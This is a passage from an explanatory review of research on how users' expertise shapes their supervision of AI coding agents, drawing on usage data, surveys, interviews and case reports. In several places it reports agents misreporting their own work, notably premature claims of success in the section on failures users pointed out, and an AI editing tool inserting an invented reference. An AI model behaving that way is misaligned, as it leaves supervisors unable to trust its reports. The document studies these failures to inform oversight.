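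The most direct evidence on expertise comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Code. The report covers roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. It includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent, so it leaves out a lot of automated use.

### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

To protect users' privacy, a model rather than a researcher read each transcript. It rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. An accountant who can't code could therefore be rated an expert when asking for a reconciliation script.

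The model also classified each session as a success, a partial success or a failure. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. Under the strictest measure, "verified success", the session had to succeed and its transcript had to contain hard evidence, such as a passing test, the user saying that the work was right, or a commit, which saves a change to a project's permanent history.

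Experts may bring different tasks from novices, so Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same subject, the same kind of work and a similar estimated value, based on what a freelancer might charge. It made these comparisons separately for people in software occupations and for everyone else.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
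| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

Even experts reached verified success in only about a third of their sessions. In the rest, many users probably got what they wanted without running a test or telling the agent that it had worked.

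Anthropic counted a session as having hit trouble if the transcript contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code. Novices may give up more often because they don't know what to tell the agent next. But a novice who closed the session and started a new one with a better instruction would look the same in the data as one who gave up for good.

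Experts ran into trouble less often than novices, and when they did, their tasks were worth roughly twice as much, so their problems were probably harder. The adjustment for task value should remove some of this difference in difficulty, but any that remains would make experts look worse at recovering from trouble than they are.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert instruction. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words.

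### Knowledge of the problem or a coding background?

Anthropic also had a model infer users' occupations, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group on verified success.

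The five-point gap between occupations is much smaller than the gap of at least 13 points between novices and intermediate users. Anthropic therefore concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem rather than on coding training. Since most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, it also concludes that a working grasp of the field brings most of the benefit and mastery adds only a little.

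Occupation is a poor measure of coding proficiency. A physicist or a financial analyst may have written code for years, and people outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues. The gap between occupations could be small partly because many of these users can code.

The expertise rating doesn't separate domain knowledge from coding skill. About 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents, and coding skill is a large part of expertise at these tasks. Anthropic's example of an expert is a user with deep knowledge of a codebase and its technical environment. A cleaner test would compare accountants who can code, accountants who can't, and programmers who know no accounting on the same reconciliation task.

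Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above the software group. This may be because they are good at delegating, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

The claim about mastery has a different weakness, which is that an average over all sessions could hide the benefit of expertise if agents mostly do acceptable work. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists of all levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience made a large difference only when it was wrong. With agents, an expert's extra knowledge might similarly matter mainly for subtle errors, and finding those would do little to raise a measure based on visible signs of success.

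The figures support the narrower conclusion that people outside software occupations who use a coding agent can get apparently successful work from it nearly as often as software professionals can.

### Two ratings from one transcript

A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings could be correlated even if expertise made no difference. For example, if an agent keeps breaking a web page for reasons unrelated to the user, a frustrated expert may start writing only "still broken", and the model may then rate them as a novice. The model could also mistake a confident user who wrongly overrules the agent for an expert, at least until something fails.

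Asking for verification affects both ratings more directly. Two accountants might end up with equally good scripts. One asks the agent to run tests, and they pass. The other opens the finished spreadsheet, sees that the totals are right and closes the session without saying so. The accountant who asked for tests gets credit for expertise and also leaves hard evidence of success, so their ratings would differ even though both did equally well.

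This can't be the whole explanation, because novices also do worse on the measure of at least partial success, which requires no hard evidence. Novice sessions failed completely 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for intermediate or more expert users. But this measure still relies on a model's reading of the transcript, so a bad session could make the user look less knowledgeable.

Anthropic acknowledges that all its ratings depend on a model's reading of the sessions. It found that the ratings fit the product's automatic records as expected, and that a stronger model agreed with them in most sessions. It also warns that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

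*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) shows how hard this labelling is. The researchers collected coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public, and two of them independently rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. Their agreement was only 0.50, where 1 means identical scores, although they ranked the sessions fairly similarly. The best AI model's agreement with the scores the two researchers settled on was 0.60. With this much noise, small differences between groups of users deserve little weight, even in a sample of 400,000.

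### What tests and commits can hide

A verified success can still contain a silent defect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed a defect still submitted code that had passed the required checks, and such a session could easily have counted as a verified success in Anthropic's records.

The definition of trouble has a similar problem, because a user's complaints count as evidence of it. A session with a wrong total may count as troubled if the user notices the error and complains, but a user who misses it will thank the agent and leave no complaint to count.

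Counting sessions with silent defects as successes could make expertise look more or less valuable than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of novice sessions and 30% of expert sessions are verified successes. If a third of the novices' successes and a tenth of the experts' contain a silent defect, the true rates are 10% and 27%, and experts do nearly three times as well instead of twice as well. But experts set off longer chains of work, in which more can go wrong. If a tenth of the novices' successes and a third of the experts' are defective, the true rates are 13.5% and 20%, and experts do only about one and a half times as well. Anthropic couldn't see whether people used the code or threw it away, so its records aren't enough to determine whether the value of expertise is overstated or understated.

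A commit is also a weak sign that useful work is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. It estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% in total, but the number of projects by only 50%.

Baumann and colleagues looked for security problems by running a scanner on each project before and after every commit. When the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, the scanner found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents had written the code together and 0.12 when people had written all of it. A third of the new warnings came from a single rule about automated build settings, not every warning is a flaw that an attacker could use, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, users had committed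 all of this code, and Anthropic would have counted a matching commit as hard evidence of success.

### How often users push back

The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects. A model rated the success of each session out of 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Yet in the sessions with Claude Code, users objected to what the agent had done in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

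High success can coexist with constant objections because users often keep correcting the agent until its work is acceptable. This supervision takes skill, but it only addresses the problems that users notice.

Pushback is also an imperfect measure of the agent's errors. Baumann and colleagues counted messages in which the user changed the requirements halfway through, which may not be the agent's fault. A model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched the researchers' own only 79% of the time.

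Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. The committed share was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, released in April. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures also cover different groups of users and tools, because the dataset more than tripled in size and the share of Claude Code sessions fell.

*SWE-chat* may be missing its worst sessions, because the logging tool doesn't save a session to the public record if the user abandons everything the agent produced. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a different collection of agent logs, also criticises *SWE-chat* for favouring successful outcomes. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned with a score of zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 59. In Anthropic's records, novices abandoned more of their troubled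 sessions than other users did, so a dataset with this gap would probably omit more of novices' failures and make expertise look less important.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent had written. Vibe coders' commits still introduced about three times as many security warnings per line as jointly written ones. A user can object repeatedly to visible details, such as the colour of a button or the wording of an error message, without asking how the site stores passwords.

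### Failures that users had to point out

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the first version of *SWE-chat*.

In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving false reports grew. A supervising user who can't check the work has to rely on the agent's report, which is risky if agents are getting better at the work faster than at describing it accurately.

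The resolution was visible in the log for only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 3% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues counted only problems to which a developer objected, so the 3% doesn't measure how often agents find their own mistakes. Mistakes that an agent repaired before the developer said anything weren't in the data.

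The study also leaves out defects that nobody noticed and those that developers fixed by hand without reporting them. It is a useful record of what people catch, but it can't provide a catch rate because the total number of errors is unknown.

### Users who notice more failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count unnoticed failures in about 21,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They used AI models to rate how skilfully each user worked with AI and to look for failures. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible if the user didn't catch or react to it.

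The most skilled users had at least one failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But all the failures were invisible in only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failed conversations, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. Potts and Sudhof attribute the higher failure rate to a rise in visible failures, which they link to skilled users' habit of questioning and repeatedly refining what the AI produces. Skilled users also took on more complex tasks.

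About 26% of the skilled users' conversations contained an unnoticed failure, compared with 21% of the least skilled users', if the count includes conversations in which the user noticed one failure and missed another. Skilled users caught far more failures, but they were no less likely to miss one. This may be partly because their tasks were harder, in which case an organisation that gives its best people the hardest work could see a similar pattern.

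The comparison is also partly circular. Passively accepting the AI's answers was the strongest sign of low skill, so users who didn't react to failures would tend to be rated low-skilled. The study measured skill with AI, not domain expertise, and the chatbots it covered were much weaker than today's agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures experience with an agent by counting a person's past sessions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

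Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But people who reach 750 sessions may already have been different from those who stopped after ten. The study also counted interruptions without checking whether they came at the right moments. A user who knows nothing about tax could interrupt an agent every few minutes and still approve a return with the wrong allowance.

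### Experience measured outside the session

Years of work experience are a crude measure of expertise, but they aren't affected by how a session turns out. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used them to study people who write code with Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article for the company behind Cursor, Schulz reports that more experienced users accepted the agent's code more often. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the data covered 86,665 developers, and an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate. If the average acceptance rate were 50%, that would be a rise to 53%.

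Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give better instructions, set clearer tasks or feel more confident in judging the results. In the records, experienced developers were slightly more likely to plan before asking for code, which is some evidence that they give better instructions. But developers can accept code they should have rejected. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership also reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did. Designers are unlikely to be better judges of code, so they may have had simpler tasks or checked less.

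Sarkar also looked at what happened to code after people accepted it. Once the agent became Cursor's default, companies merged 39% more code changes into their projects, and the share they later reversed did not change significantly. Reversals are a better sign of errors than anything in a transcript, because they can reflect problems people discover weeks later. But the comparison involved only 32 organisations and did not separate experienced developers from beginners. Reversal rates by experience would be better evidence of who catches errors than acceptance rates are.

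Developers have since begun to delegate harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a later study of 500 companies by Melas-Kyriazi and Sarkar, reports that complex requests grew by 68% between July 2025 and March 2026, while simple ones grew by 22%. As tasks get harder to check, a user's decision to accept the result becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) registers a design that measures expertise and success separately instead of inferring both from the same transcript. Before the day of the experiment, participants take tests and answer questions about their coding knowledge, career, AI expertise and general mental abilities. The researchers then score their work against a rubric. The same AI models also attempt every task alone, so the researchers can see whether people improve on the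 models' results. None of the six measures covers knowledge of a field outside software, so the experiment won't test how much an accountant's knowledge of accounting helps.

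## What supervisors of agents report in interviews and surveys

Session records contain what users typed, but rarely why they trusted one result and rejected another. Researchers can ask about this in interviews and surveys, which are good evidence of how people supervise agents, what they find tiring about it and the reasons they give. Neither method can measure what share of defects people catch, because someone who missed a silent defect doesn't know there is anything to report. Asking people how well they check doesn't solve this, since most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident about code whose defects they had missed.

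### Shortcuts in review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen of them had programmed for at least seven years. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan and splitting large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent at work, partly because the jobs they gave it in production software usually took a minute or less.

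Reviewing the finished code was harder. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time figuring out code they hadn't written. Others said they had to review everything again after each fix they requested, because the agent might have changed something else. One still read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. But the developers had also found ways to check less.

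Several supervisors reviewed the agent's plan carefully and then assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This saves a lot of reading, and catching a bad plan early is useful, but an agent can depart from even a good plan.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the specification and tests captured everything the designer wanted. The argument is reasonable, but that guarantee is very hard to give. In *Looks Fine to Me*, code with silent defects passed the supplied tests.

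Skimming was common too. One developer glanced through the list of functions before submitting code and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. They also compared the agent's actions with its running explanation and were satisfied if the two matched. A match is evidence that the agent did what it described, but what it described could still be the wrong thing to do. Skimming isn't always careless, though, as Ryo's quick look at the plot of the fly's legs shows.

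The interviewers disagreed at first about these habits, which one saw as risky shortcuts and the other as ways of coping. They eventually agreed to describe the habits as imperfect but necessary for a good-enough review. The interviews are better evidence that the habits were necessary than that the reviews were good enough, because the developers explained convincingly why they couldn't read everything, but nobody counted the errors that got through. Agents also take on much longer jobs now than they did in mid-2025, so reviewers have more to skim.

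### Reviewing what you don't know

The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent on subjects the developer knew little about. One developer said of unfamiliar code libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

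This developer had programmed for more than ten years, and much of that knowledge carries over to a new language. They could follow the logic and might well notice a missing step, but they were less likely to know how Go programs tend to fail. For example, an unhandled error stops a Python program, but a Go function usually returns an error as an ordinary value, and a program that ignores the value keeps running. A reviewer used to Python could easily miss a line that discards the error from saving a file. The feature would work until a save failed, and then data would be lost without warning.

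The researchers interviewed the developer but did not inspect the code, so the feature may have been good. Seventeen interviews also can't establish how common such cases are. But a company that recorded only whether someone had read every line would have counted this review as thorough.

An engineering manager in the same study gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result if they agreed. Two different agents should be less likely to share a misunderstanding than two runs of the same agent. But the manager's agents included Cline and GitHub Copilot, which users can run on the same underlying model, and in that case their agreement may be little better evidence than getting the same result from one agent twice.

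The Reddit discussions analysed in *The Work Behind Delegation* include some more careful versions of this practice. One developer had models from several companies audit each other's work because each had "its own biases and blindspots". Another had one model write a plan and a second criticise it until the two agreed. Disagreement between models is useful because it shows which parts need a closer look. But a developer has to know the library to decide which model is right. Otherwise they can only wait for the models to agree, and the models may agree on the wrong answer.

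### What experienced developers keep for themselves

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) describe much closer supervision. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged almost 13 years.

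These developers kept control of design. Eleven of the 13 wrote the plan for a new feature themselves or revised the agent's draft, and the other two were only fixing bugs. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Half of the survey respondents mentioned setting the software's requirements and overall structure themselves, although the researchers had not asked about control.

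The developers gave several reasons. They wanted code that other people could read and maintain, and found it hard to explain to an agent everything this involved. Customers depended on their software. When they knew a project well, they had a clear idea of what they wanted and found it frustrating to get there through repeated prompts. Sixty-five of the 99 said their own expertise was critical to using agents effectively.

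Huang and colleagues also counted how many respondents described various kinds of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
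| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The numbers are small because respondents raised these points themselves in written answers, and most said nothing about any given kind of work. The researchers emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 6% responded. Most respondents were AI enthusiasts, yet few trusted agents with business logic, such as the accountant's rules about late payments.

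These are opinions about the agents of 2025, and some are out of date because agents now complete complex tasks that they would have failed then. Huang and colleagues accept that line-by-line review may become less necessary, but expect production software to keep needing human supervision. Some of the developers' reasons will probably last longer than others. A developer who does complex work themselves because agents get it wrong can delegate it once agents get it right. One respondent, however, reviewed everything because they were responsible for what they delivered, and they would still be responsible if the agent were better.

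The observed developers also seemed to supervise differently outside their expertise. Nine developers working in their own field reviewed every change. Three with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead the coding and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and how the program behaved. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger to track down a fault. Another developer, working on an unfamiliar project, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the project fitted together.

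The paper's title presents all of this as control, but watching how a program behaves gives weaker control than reading its code, because watching works best on visible failures. The comparison is also tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one of the nine was working in his own field. The developers knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual. That could partly explain why they seem so much stricter than the people interviewed, who were using similar agents in the same summer.

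### How demanding developers find supervision

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about the burden of supervising agents. Of these, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 57% said the same about not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Half reported a lighter workload and also found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

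Some of the effort comes from errors that are hard to see. Thirty-nine per cent said they often received output that was plausible but incorrect, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Respondents could count only the errors they eventually noticed, so both problems may be more common than reported. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 mostly experienced engineers, of whom 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code.

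Half of the developers in the larger survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. People have little reason to admit this if it isn't true, so the true share is unlikely to be much lower. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to agree, but the link was weak, and the survey can't show which came first. Training these developers in their field might help less than giving them time to use what they know.

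Wu and colleagues also asked about the actions agents take while they work. An agent may ask permission to read a file of passwords or run a command that deletes data, and the finished code may not show that it did either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance.

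Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, so these approvals were not necessarily mistakes. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that telling staff about past incidents will make them check agents' actions more closely.

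The sample is self-selected, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded most of the others because people had answered too quickly. This probably removed some honest answers, but the main results went in the same direction in both recruited groups.

### Judging a program by running it

People who can't program now also use AI to make software. Many of them practise vibe coding, which means describing the program they want, running whatever the AI produces and prompting again if something looks wrong. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders early in 2026, split equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. The table gives each group's median agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

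| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The professionals and non-developers did not differ significantly on the first two statements, which were about running the code to see if it worked and being aware that it might contain hidden problems. They differed in how often they said they checked AI-written code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers.

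Prompting again can fix a bug efficiently, but it can also go on for a long time. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Chou and colleagues of people who livestreamed their vibe coding. One non-professional in the study pasted in 31 error messages in a row.

The differences between the groups faded once Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how much people used vibe coding, how long they had done it and how much they coded without it. Experience may still matter, because time spent coding without AI is a large part of what makes someone a professional, and people who did more of it checked AI code more often and were less inclined to prompt again. Professionals may also be more embarrassed to admit that they don't check. Three-quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT and few used a dedicated coding agent, so many of the answers probably describe chatbots.

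Fawzy and colleagues grouped people by programming experience rather than by how well they knew the problem their program was meant to solve. The accountant with the reconciliation script would count as a non-developer, but she can run the script on last month's ledger and compare the result with the one she worked out by hand. Someone who knows no accounting could run it on the same ledger and learn only that it produces a table. How much users learn from running a program depends on how well they know what it should produce. Even the accountant would learn nothing about how the script handles situations that didn't arise last month.

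Experienced developers combine this kind of check with others. One participant in *The Work Behind Delegation* first looked at how many tests passed, then tried out the new feature by hand in unplanned ways. Another looked for gaps between the finished work and what they had wanted, because a written plan never captured all of it and the agent guessed the rest. A user who can't program still knows best what they wanted, so they can look for many of these gaps too.

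### Social scientists who use coding agents

Social scientists have expertise outside software and increasingly let agents write the code for their research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026. Although 81% had tried AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often, compared with about 5% of researchers in education, communication and public health.

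Junior researchers used agents most. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them regularly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The people who supervise agents in these fields have therefore often had the least time to learn how results in their field go wrong. They may, however, work more closely with the code and data than their professors, who are two steps away from the analysis when they supervise a student who supervises an agent.

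Of the regular users, 97% had AI write code for their research, mostly to analyse data. That code contains scientific decisions, such as which respondents to leave out and how to handle missing answers. As with the flies, a bad decision can produce a believable number. Anthropic asked the researchers what they used AI for and how much they produced, but not how they checked the AI's work.

Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted detectably more papers to journals. Submissions may rise later, since agents were new and papers take months to finish. Anthropic also suggests that agents may help more with starting a project than with perfecting a paper, and that early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic recruited the researchers for a study that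 offered access to its paid accounts, so the sample leans towards people interested in AI.

Of these researchers, 88% rated AI's effect on the productivity of social scientists above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on the social sciences as a whole. Anthropic has begun a randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code, and plans to assess both the content and the amount of their work.

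## Cases in which domain knowledge exposed an error or its absence let one through

Case reports can trace a single error from when an agent makes it to when somebody notices it, which surveys and usage records rarely can. They help explain how errors get past reviewers, but not how often, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found, and people tend to write up the dramatic ones. An expert catching a mistake also doesn't prove that a non-expert would have missed it. Haste, loose permissions or the lack of any review may explain a case better than missing knowledge does.

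### One fly in place of the group

In the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh observed, the correct calculation for each light condition was:

group average = (fly 1's average + fly 2's average + … + fly n's average) / n

The agent in effect used one fly with a lot of labelled data for every term, so the result was that fly's average, whatever the other flies did. Some invented speeds, in millimetres per second, show how this can go unnoticed:

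| | Light off | Light on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Fly B | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Fly C | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Fly D | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Fly E | 19 | 22 | 3 |
| Correct group average | 12 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Five copies of fly C | 12 | 16 | 4 |

If the laboratory accepts any figure within 0.5 of the right answer, an agent that copies fly C passes and one that copies fly D fails. The real agent happened to pick a fly like C.

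The scientists also cared about the differences between flies. In the full data, the effect of the light ranges from 2 to 6, which helps a biologist judge how far to trust the average. Five copies of fly C hide this variation because each shows an effect of exactly 4.

Recognising this error takes little knowledge of flies, since anyone with basic training in statistics would object to measuring one animal and reporting on a group. The scientists found the error because they were testing agents and so read the records of the run. A biologist who only wanted the answer would have known just as much but, given a tidy output file, would have had no obvious reason to look further.

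### Leg labels that are one frame out

In the leg-movement task, the agent had to use a file of leg positions to label each video frame by whether a leg was in the air (swing) or on the ground (stance). A second file listed the frames in which the fly was walking, and the agent had to discard the labels for all other frames. The two files therefore had to line up frame by frame.

Python numbers frames from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so labels produced in the two languages can be one frame apart. Suppose a leg takes a step every 20 frames, with eight frames in the air (swing) and 12 on the ground (stance). If every label moves one frame later, the first frame of each swing is labelled as stance and the first frame of each stance as swing, so 10% of the labels are wrong. A test that compares the total time in swing will still pass, because the leg still appears to spend eight frames in the air.

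Ryo, the lead researcher, plots the leg positions to check that the legs alternate. The plot doesn't reveal the shift because those positions are correct. It's meant for cruder mistakes, such as plotting the wrong part of the body.

A programmer is more likely to suspect a one-frame shift, but it takes a biologist to decide whether it matters. The shift is harmless in a study of how long flies keep their legs in the air, but it could ruin a study of exactly when a leg lifts after a light comes on.

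### Who caught the errors in an X-ray experiment

In both fly examples, people checked the work after the agent had finished. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist and a team of agents working together for more than 50 hours, over three experiments at a US X-ray facility. They were mapping films of tiny rods, some lying flat and some standing on end. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the plots.

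Afterwards, AI models read all the messages and traced 392 corrections. The totals for the three experiments are:

| | Introduced the error | Caught it first | Fixed it in a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |

The models couldn't trace the other 36 errors to a particular message. Most errors have no entry in the last column because fixing them only required dropping a mistaken belief, or because the same message pointed out the error and reported the fix.

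The agents did most of the checking, and in 127 cases an agent caught its own error. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught 15% of the errors, often by looking at the plots. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place, but the scientist saw that the points on the map were still on a 0.05-millimetre grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

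Noticing the grid took attention more than physics, but catching other errors depended more on knowing the science. The scientist noticed that the agents had reported directions for rods where the X-ray pattern had no valid peak, and that the measurements were drifting towards the standing rods when the target was the lying ones. The agents were good at diagnosing a problem from code and logs once somebody had pointed to it.

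The scientist made mistakes too, and the agents caught nearly all of them. The mistakes included naming the wrong data folder, giving a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and saying that no data existed when the files were already on the disk. More training in physics would have done little to prevent these slips.

The agents also reduced the expertise needed for the experiments. According to Luthra and colleagues, this kind of work usually takes three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation. With the agents, one scientist set up each experiment in about two hours, whereas even a basic version used to take roughly six.

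The counts are approximate. A person who rechecked samples of the traced corrections and decisions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. Only one scientist took part, and nobody ran the experiment without one, so the agents might eventually have caught some of the 57 errors that the scientist caught. The counts also omit errors that nobody caught.

### Approving a plan without understanding it

In *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (Monospace Mentor, 2026), Jochen Lillich, a veteran operations engineer, describes losing a day to a plan he didn't understand. He was building a small interactive website that connected to Twitch, a livestreaming service, when his coding agent proposed making the connection more resilient. The paragraph describing the plan was full of terms such as "cleanup tombstone" and "operation fencing". The work involved OAuth, which lets a website use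 someone's account on another service without their password, and EventSub, which Twitch uses to notify other programs of events. Lillich knew nothing about either, but he liked resilience and assumed that the agent understood them, so he approved the plan.

After several hours, a separate agent reviewed the result and found too many flaws to save it. Lillich told the first agent to try again in smaller steps. This time it produced a lot of code, with tests, that seemed to cover every conceivable situation. One part handled the case where Twitch issued a login token but the website failed to store it. Lillich finally asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it, and the reviewer concluded that it was not.

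Lillich blames his lack of knowledge ("I could not read the blueprint well enough to stop it"), and that is a good explanation. Someone who had built such connections before would probably have seen at once that the plan was excessive. But the question that ended the project required no knowledge of OAuth. Lillich knew he was building a simple website, and before approving the plan he could have asked for a plain explanation of what it would protect the site from. His experience may even have worked against him, because operations engineers are trained to value resilience.

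### Invented sources

Knowing a field well doesn't help if nobody thinks there is anything to check. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University's School of Nursing, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that one of these tools inserted an invented reference into a paper, and that Topaz learned of it only when the journal asked.

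Topaz knew his own field and this weakness of AI, but he had wanted help with presentation, so he had little reason to expect a change in content. A program could have found the addition by comparing the reference lists before and after, which requires no knowledge of nursing.

Topaz later led an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, and that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. The cases that become public are evidently a small and unusual share of the total. According to Bove, the proportion of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

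Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine whether the invented references came from careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or "paper mills", which sell fake research. The audit also didn't estimate how many invented references it had missed. Bove concludes that experts are no less likely to be fooled than anyone else, but the audit doesn't support this because it didn't compare them with non-experts.

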